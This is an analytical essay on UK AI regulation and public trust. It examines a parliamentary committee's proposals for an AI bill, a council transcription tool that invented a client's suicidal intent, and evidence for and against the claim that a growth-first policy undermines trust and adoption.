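The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, reached a similar view after an inquiry of more than a year. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, it said that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot risks. It called for a dedicated AI bill. The main proposals, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) and Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, are:

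- **Regulation:** a single independent regulator with a statutory basis, which could set codes of practice and penalise wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone supplied or used them, and some uses, such as inferring people's emotions, would be illegal.
- **Developers' duties:** everyone in the supply chain would have to check for and prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. How much they had to do would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk.
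- **Redress:** organisations would have to say when they use AI that significantly affects people, and the regulator would be the central place to raise concerns. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions, because having a human somewhere in the process doesn't mean that the human really decides.

The committee goes further than Marcus did in 2024. She asked for stronger regulators but didn't call for a regulator for AI or a ban on the most powerful systems. The committee would prohibit very powerful AI, including superintelligence, that risks "widespread and very serious harm".

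A bill this broad would take a long time to pass and could soon be out of date. The committee proposes putting general principles in the law and leaving the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to change. This would do much to keep the rules current, but companies would be less certain what the law required, and Parliament would have less control over the detail. The bill would still take a long time to pass, and the proposed ban on very powerful AI could slow it further, since MPs would have to agree on which systems were too dangerous before anyone had built them.

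Rules could also delay access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The EU has a broad AI law and the UK doesn't, so the four-point gap gives a very rough idea of the effect such a law might have on releases. Other differences between the two markets could explain some of the gap.

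The government had two months to respond to the committee. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, complained that the deadline of 14 November had passed without a response.

### The council transcription tool

Marcus told MPs about an AI transcription tool that had invented an episode of suicidal intent for one of a council's clients. The institute found the error while helping the council work out how to evaluate the tool. She didn't name the council or the supplier, or say whether staff caught the mistake in time. If they missed it, it could have stayed in the client's file.

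Under present law, the council should have tested the tool. Under the UK GDPR, it is responsible for the accuracy of its records and must assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. Its staff have responsibilities too, and SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* lists inadequate testing and failing to verify an AI system's output among the taskforce's examples of professional negligence. The supplier's duty to test comes mostly from its contract with the council. Marcus told MPs that one way to test a system is to ask it the same question 1,000 times, but that this may be beyond a local council.

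The council could stop using the tool, and the Information Commissioner could order the council to stop if it was breaking data protection law. But the supplier has no general duty to report the mistake to other councils that use the same product, so each of them might have to find the mistake itself.

The person affected can ask for a copy of their file and have the false entry corrected, and the council would normally have to tell anyone it had shared the entry with. If the council had based a decision on the entry, the person could ask a court to review that decision, a risk that Marcus mentioned to MPs. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that, to get compensation for negligence, the person would usually have to show that they would not have suffered the loss "but for" the mistake. However, they would first need to suspect that something was wrong, and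 few people ask to see the notes of a conversation they took part in.

Marcus hasn't said how her preferred law would handle this case, but the committee's proposals give a good indication. Under them, the supplier would have to check the tool for invented statements before selling it, and the council would still have to check how the tool worked with its own staff and clients. An independent regulator with the power to stop harmful products could withdraw the tool from every council at once. The person would know that AI had written the notes and where to complain if they were wrong.

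A lot would depend on how the law classified the tool. The committee would put lighter requirements on low-risk systems, and according to Rijo its examples include simple administrative tasks. A supplier could easily argue that typing up notes is a simple administrative task. The classification would have to take into account what the notes were for, because the same tool is low-risk in a meeting about parking and high-risk in a conversation about someone's mental health.

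Testing could miss a mistake that occurs only once in several thousand conversations. Marcus told MPs that generative AI might never be appropriate in some high-risk situations, and that being clear about those "red lines" would help public trust. Where councils use it to take notes, someone who was in the room needs to check them, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

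## The argument that putting growth first will cost public trust

When the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, Marcus said there would be "no bigger roadblock to AI's transformative potential than a failure in public confidence", as the Science Media Centre reported. Ministers wanted growth, so she argued for regulation on those grounds. If people don't trust AI, they won't use it, and the economic benefits won't arrive.

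She didn't spell out the steps in between, but her other statements and those of her colleagues fill them in:

1. People expect the government to protect them from harm caused by AI.
2. A growth-first policy doesn't provide that protection.
3. People who don't get the protection they expect lose trust in AI and in the government.
4. People who don't trust AI are slower to use it, or actively resist it.
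5. The economy gains from AI only if people and organisations use it.

Marcus makes the claim about expectations herself, usually citing the Ada Lovelace Institute's 72% figure. She has also said that safeguards lag behind the use of AI. Octavia Field Reid, an associate director at the institute, blamed the government more directly. In 2025, the technology news site DIGIT quoted Field Reid as saying that the government's "inaction in legislating" contrasted with public concern and that this gap "creates a risk of backlash".

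Nuala Polo, the institute's UK public policy lead, told TechRound that people who don't expect government policy to protect them take up new technology less readily and may also lose faith in the government. Marcus had put this more positively in January 2025, when she said that addressing AI's broader harms would "secure their trust". Ministers already accept that growth depends on adoption, since the Action Plan relies on spreading the use of AI.

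### Protection for its own sake

People may also deserve protection from AI's harms whether or not protecting them helps the economy. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted that AI could bring growth, but called for action mainly because AI can damage people's rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. Unlike the trust argument, the committee's argument would hold even if people were happy to use unregulated AI.

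Marcus often points out that people can't opt out of public services, which supports the argument based on rights better than the one based on growth. When MPs asked her in October 2025 why people would worry about government data when they already share so much with Tesco, she said that after a data breach she could leave Tesco's Clubcard scheme and shop elsewhere. "I do not have that luxury if there is public provision," she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Digital centre of Government*, 2025).

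This is a good reason to hold a council to a higher standard than a supermarket. But someone who distrusts the council's AI system still has to apply for housing, so their distrust doesn't directly reduce the use of AI. It could do so indirectly, for example if voters object, staff refuse to use the system, or people hold back information. The Tony Blair Institute gives a Dutch example of this last risk, in which a court ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit fraud, and warned of a "chilling effect" that would make people less willing to share their data.

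### Whether growth-first policy lowers trust

Government policy has also changed since Marcus made her argument. Narayan said in October 2026 that public safety was his "non-negotiable priority", and ministers have sought the inspection powers that Smith described. Later that month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised to unlock AI's opportunities "in every postcode" and to keep the UK safe from threats. "Growth-first" describes the policy of January 2025 better than that of late 2026, although there is still no AI bill.

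It is difficult to show that the missing bill has itself reduced trust. Most people in the institute's late 2025 poll suspected that the government would favour technology companies, but the poll didn't follow the same people over time, so it can't show whether the delay changed their minds. Many respondents probably didn't know that Labour had promised a bill.

People are more likely to notice when AI goes wrong. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November 2026 that recent incidents involving AI agents had damaged trust. A lack of rules could reduce trust indirectly by allowing more incidents. This is a plausible version of Polo's claim, but it holds only if UK rules would have prevented the incidents. They might not have, because foreign companies develop most of the leading models.

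### Cases of backlash and delay

Marcus's best historical evidence is what she called "past backlash against medical data sharing". She didn't name a case, but England has two well-known ones. The NHS abandoned care.data, a plan to collect GP records centrally, in 2016. The government paused a similar plan in 2021, when, within a few weeks, more than a million people opted out of sharing their data. In both cases, distrust held back a programme that could have helped medical research.

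These cases support the link between low trust and backlash, but they don't show that new laws prevent backlash. Data protection law already covered both programmes. Many people objected because they felt nobody had properly told them about the plans or asked what they thought. This fits Marcus's recommendation in the same statement for more public engagement and deliberation on health data.

Digital ID is a more recent example. In autumn 2025 the government planned to make it mandatory. A lawyer quoted by IT Brief UK in May 2026 said the government had dropped the mandatory scheme "after backlash" and was pursuing a voluntary one. Marcus had declined to tell MPs whether digital ID should be mandatory, but she had warned that people worry about a "two-tier society" and about "scope creep", where a system gradually takes on new purposes. The retreat shows that public resistance can change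 a government technology programme quite quickly. Because people were objecting to compulsion as well as to the technology, the case is weaker evidence about what happens when AI lacks regulation.

The institute's other examples concern organisations. In December 2025 Parker cited a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, in which a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adopting AI. She also wrote that many police forces had lacked confidence to use newer biometric technology, such as facial recognition, without proper guardrails.

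Both examples suggest that clearer rules could speed up adoption, but neither depends much on public trust. A GP may worry about who is liable for a mistake even if every patient is happy with the software. The police example shows this more clearly, because forces hesitated over a technology that most of the public thought was useful.

Ministers seem to have accepted the argument for rules in this area. Parker noted that the government was consulting on a legal framework for police biometrics, and Jones lists facial recognition among the subjects of bills in the May 2026 King's Speech. A government can think that rules help adoption in one field without concluding that it needs an AI bill covering every field.

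### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

The spread of chatbots is some evidence against the claim that low trust slows adoption. When Ipsos surveyed 3,727 people for the Tony Blair Institute in May and June 2025, more than half of UK adults had used generative AI in the previous year, though it had been widely available for less than three years. Over roughly the same period, concern about AI also rose in the institute's surveys.

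The Tony Blair Institute's poll also suggests a different explanation, that people may come to trust AI by using it. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. If so, ministers who want more trust should get more people using AI, and waiting for a law could reduce trust.

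But the same figures would appear if people who already trusted AI chose to use it. In one town, half the residents might trust AI and start using it, while the other half avoid it. In another, employers might give half the residents an AI tool, which they then come to trust. A single survey afterwards would find the same pattern in both towns, so it couldn't show whether trust had led to use or use had led to trust.

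A third factor could also produce the pattern. Younger people, for example, may both use AI more and worry about it less. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity, and weekly users were still 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity. This makes age or income a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether trust or use came first.

The Tony Blair Institute acknowledges that the relationship is "potentially circular", and warns in an appendix that its results aren't evidence about the effects of any policy. To find out whether use builds trust, researchers could give an AI tool to a random half of a group and question everyone again a few months later. To test Marcus's argument, they could instead tell a random half of people that an independent regulator had approved the tool, and see whether more of that half decided to use it.

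The most common barrier to using generative AI in the poll was a lack of trust in its content, which 38% of people chose. This gives Marcus only limited support because the question was about what AI tools produce. A person may avoid a chatbot because it makes things up, and a new regulator wouldn't necessarily fix that. Younger people cited this barrier more often than older people, even though they were more positive about AI, so people can distrust a chatbot's answers and still find it useful.

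A comparison between countries supports her argument better. In a 30-country Ipsos survey that the Tony Blair Institute cites, people were more excited about AI in countries where they trusted their government to regulate it. Helen Margetts, a guest author of the institute's paper, said that enthusiasm is "strongly related" to trust in the institutions that regulate AI, according to *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025). However, people may trust their government to regulate AI even where the rules aren't strict, and countries differ in many other ways. The Tony Blair Institute considered this evidence and still advised against a "big, all-encompassing" AI bill, preferring stronger regulators in each sector.

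Trust may matter more for some kinds of AI than others. The Tony Blair Institute distinguishes between tools that people choose to use, such as ChatGPT, and systems imposed on them, such as software that decides on benefits. People who doubt a chatbot can still try it and stop whenever they like, but they can't do the same with a benefits system, where the institute's surveys found much of the concern. The rapid spread of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that the public would accept AI in welfare or policing.

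### Why regulation isn't sufficient

Marcus qualified the trust argument more in her October 2025 evidence to MPs than in her shorter statements. "Adequate regulation is not going to be sufficient for there to be public trust," she said. She gave the example of technology the government used during Covid, such as contact tracing apps. She said the UK probably had some of the best regulation and oversight of these tools in the world, yet public trust in them fluctuated. People from Black, Asian and other minority ethnic backgrounds, she said, were more worried about their data and less likely to use the tools.

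Marcus was working in government at the time, so she was speaking partly from experience. She explained that trust also depends on what a technology is for, who uses it, how they introduce it and how the state has treated people before. A law can influence some of these, but it can't quickly change a person's past experience of the police or the benefits office.

Other industries have had the same problem. The Tony Blair Institute points out that Germany decided to close its nuclear power plants after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and that genetically modified crops have struggled in many countries because people dislike them. Europe regulates both industries strictly.

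Computing's *Breaking the doom loop*, a 2026 article about rebuilding trust in AI, describes legislation as necessary but not sufficient for trust. Calling it necessary may be too strong, because the article also describes how Camden Council in London worked with residents to write a charter for its use of data and AI without waiting for a new law. The council's own technology chief gave this account, so it shows that the approach is possible but not how well it worked.

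Nesta, an innovation charity, provides a little more evidence from its workshops on Magic Notes, an AI transcription tool for social workers. TechRound reports that 13% of participants were satisfied with the existing social care process before the workshops, and that 74% thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks afterwards. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a 61-point rise in support. But most participants did favour the tool after learning how it worked and how staff reviewed its output. They needed safeguards they could understand, which didn't have to come from an AI bill.

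Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data and gave evidence alongside Marcus, said that people tend to resist technology when they feel they have no control over it, and that involving them also makes the technology better suited to its task. Marcus made a similar point, citing a public dialogue on digital identity. The 96 participants began by thinking about convenience, but by the end they wanted paper alternatives and proof that biometric checks didn't discriminate.

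### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on something, while trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. A system can easily have one without the other. An advertising campaign could persuade people to trust a faulty system, and a scandal elsewhere could put them off a good one.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Marcus whether headlines about the Ministry of Defence losing data on Afghan nationals undermined public trust. Marcus replied that the question was "less about the headlines" and more about whether the systems were trustworthy. Onwurah objected that trust often depends on perception rather than evidence. Marcus said she had no particular view on the headlines, and returned to whether public bodies have an incentive to follow data protection law.

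Her priority is right, because trust in an unsafe system would leave people worse off. But Onwurah found a gap in the argument, which is that people decide whether to use AI based on what they believe about it. If a new law made AI much safer and nobody noticed, it would protect people without increasing adoption.

To close this gap, the government would need to show people good evidence that its safeguards work, and it may not have any. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) describes a report by the institute, which found that the government lacks ways to measure whether AI oversight is working. This is a fair criticism of ministers, but without such measurements the institute also can't show that the oversight it recommends would increase trust.

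### Her doubts about productivity

Marcus is not convinced that AI will deliver the gains ministers have promised. In June 2025 she told the New Statesman, in *The deployment of AI often outpaces our ability to govern it effectively*, that she expected less progress on "bold claims about productivity gains" than in areas such as quantitative reasoning. In October she told MPs that there was no evidence for the government's general claims.

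Marcus cited two trials of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The first covered 20,000 civil servants, and the government used it to claim savings that she put at 20 minutes a day. The civil servants had estimated the savings themselves, and people are often bad at judging how long a task would otherwise have taken. The second trial, by the Department for Business and Trade, was smaller, but Marcus thought it was more careful because researchers also watched people work. The researchers found that Copilot helped with some tasks and made others worse, including data analysis in Excel, and they found no clear link between saving time and being more productive.

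This makes sense, since a civil servant who saves 20 minutes on emails may spend that time on something useless. Marcus also cited an MIT study in which only 5% of companies that had integrated AI saw faster revenue growth. The study is less relevant to the public sector, where a hospital could use AI to treat more patients without earning more revenue.

Marcus wanted "what works" centres, which would collect evidence on which uses of AI succeed and share it across the public sector. She also said departments were using results from older, narrower kinds of AI to justify spending on generative AI.

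AI models have improved greatly since October 2025, so those trials are a poor guide to what current tools can do. Her criticism of the measurements holds up better, because a more capable model doesn't make people's estimates of their own time more accurate. Getting tools into regular use also remains difficult. Webb (2026) writes in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?* that many never get past the pilot stage, and suggests that involving communities from the start could help.

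Her doubts about the gains from AI slightly weaken her claim that there is "no bigger roadblock" than low public confidence, because if the gains are uncertain, so is the economic cost of low trust. She also told MPs that old IT systems and poor data hold back AI in public services. Low public confidence is a serious obstacle in some areas, but she offered no evidence that it is a bigger one than these.

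### Critics, ministers and business

Some critics think the UK has worried too much about safety. Bhatti, in *UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan Offers a Promising Pathway for Future UK*, welcomed the January 2025 plan as a shift away from "an excessive focus on AI safety". She leads UK and EU digital policy at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Her short statement doesn't say which safety work was excessive, and the UK had passed no AI law for the plan to shift away from. The incidents of 2026 have also made her complaint harder to defend. But it reflects a reasonable concern that delaying a useful medical tool can harm patients too.

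Ministers hope that people will come round to AI when they see what it can do for them. Narayan has talked about machines that give care workers more time with the people they look after. The Tony Blair Institute makes the argument in more detail, recommending that the government start with uses whose benefits people can see, such as booking medical appointments. This could work well, and nobody has to wait for Parliament. But the early tools have to be good, and the institute accepts that unreliable ones could harden people's doubts. Ministers would therefore still need to test tools carefully before launching them.

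Reynolds's worry about losing access to new models, which Constantin reported, is harder to answer. If he is right, regulation could reduce adoption even if it increased trust, because people can't use a model that its developer won't release in the UK.

Marcus answers the charge that rules hold back growth by arguing that businesses need them too. In her July 2024 statement for the Ada Lovelace Institute, she said that good governance would give businesses and public bodies the confidence to adopt AI, and give developers and investors "regulatory clarity and certainty". At a Westminster event in January 2026, she argued that the UK has to manage technology's risks to benefit from it, according to Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call for cross-industry AI*.

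Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, which represents around 20,000 business leaders, supported her. Young said company boards don't know who is liable if an AI system they adopt causes harm. "Businesses don't fear regulation. They fear uncertainty," she said. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *UK needs AI legislation to create trust so companies can plug AI* similarly warns that British industries may not trust AI enough to spend time and money learning to use it.

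This is probably the strongest economic argument for regulation, and it doesn't depend on how the public feels. But it supports clear rules, which may not be the same as strict ones. A short law on liability might reassure a company more than a broad AI Act whose terms the courts would take years to interpret. Young's members also mostly buy AI rather than build it, so they gain when the law puts more responsibility on developers. She said uncertainty hurts small firms most because they can't afford large legal teams. The same firms would struggle most with the paperwork if the new rules were complicated.
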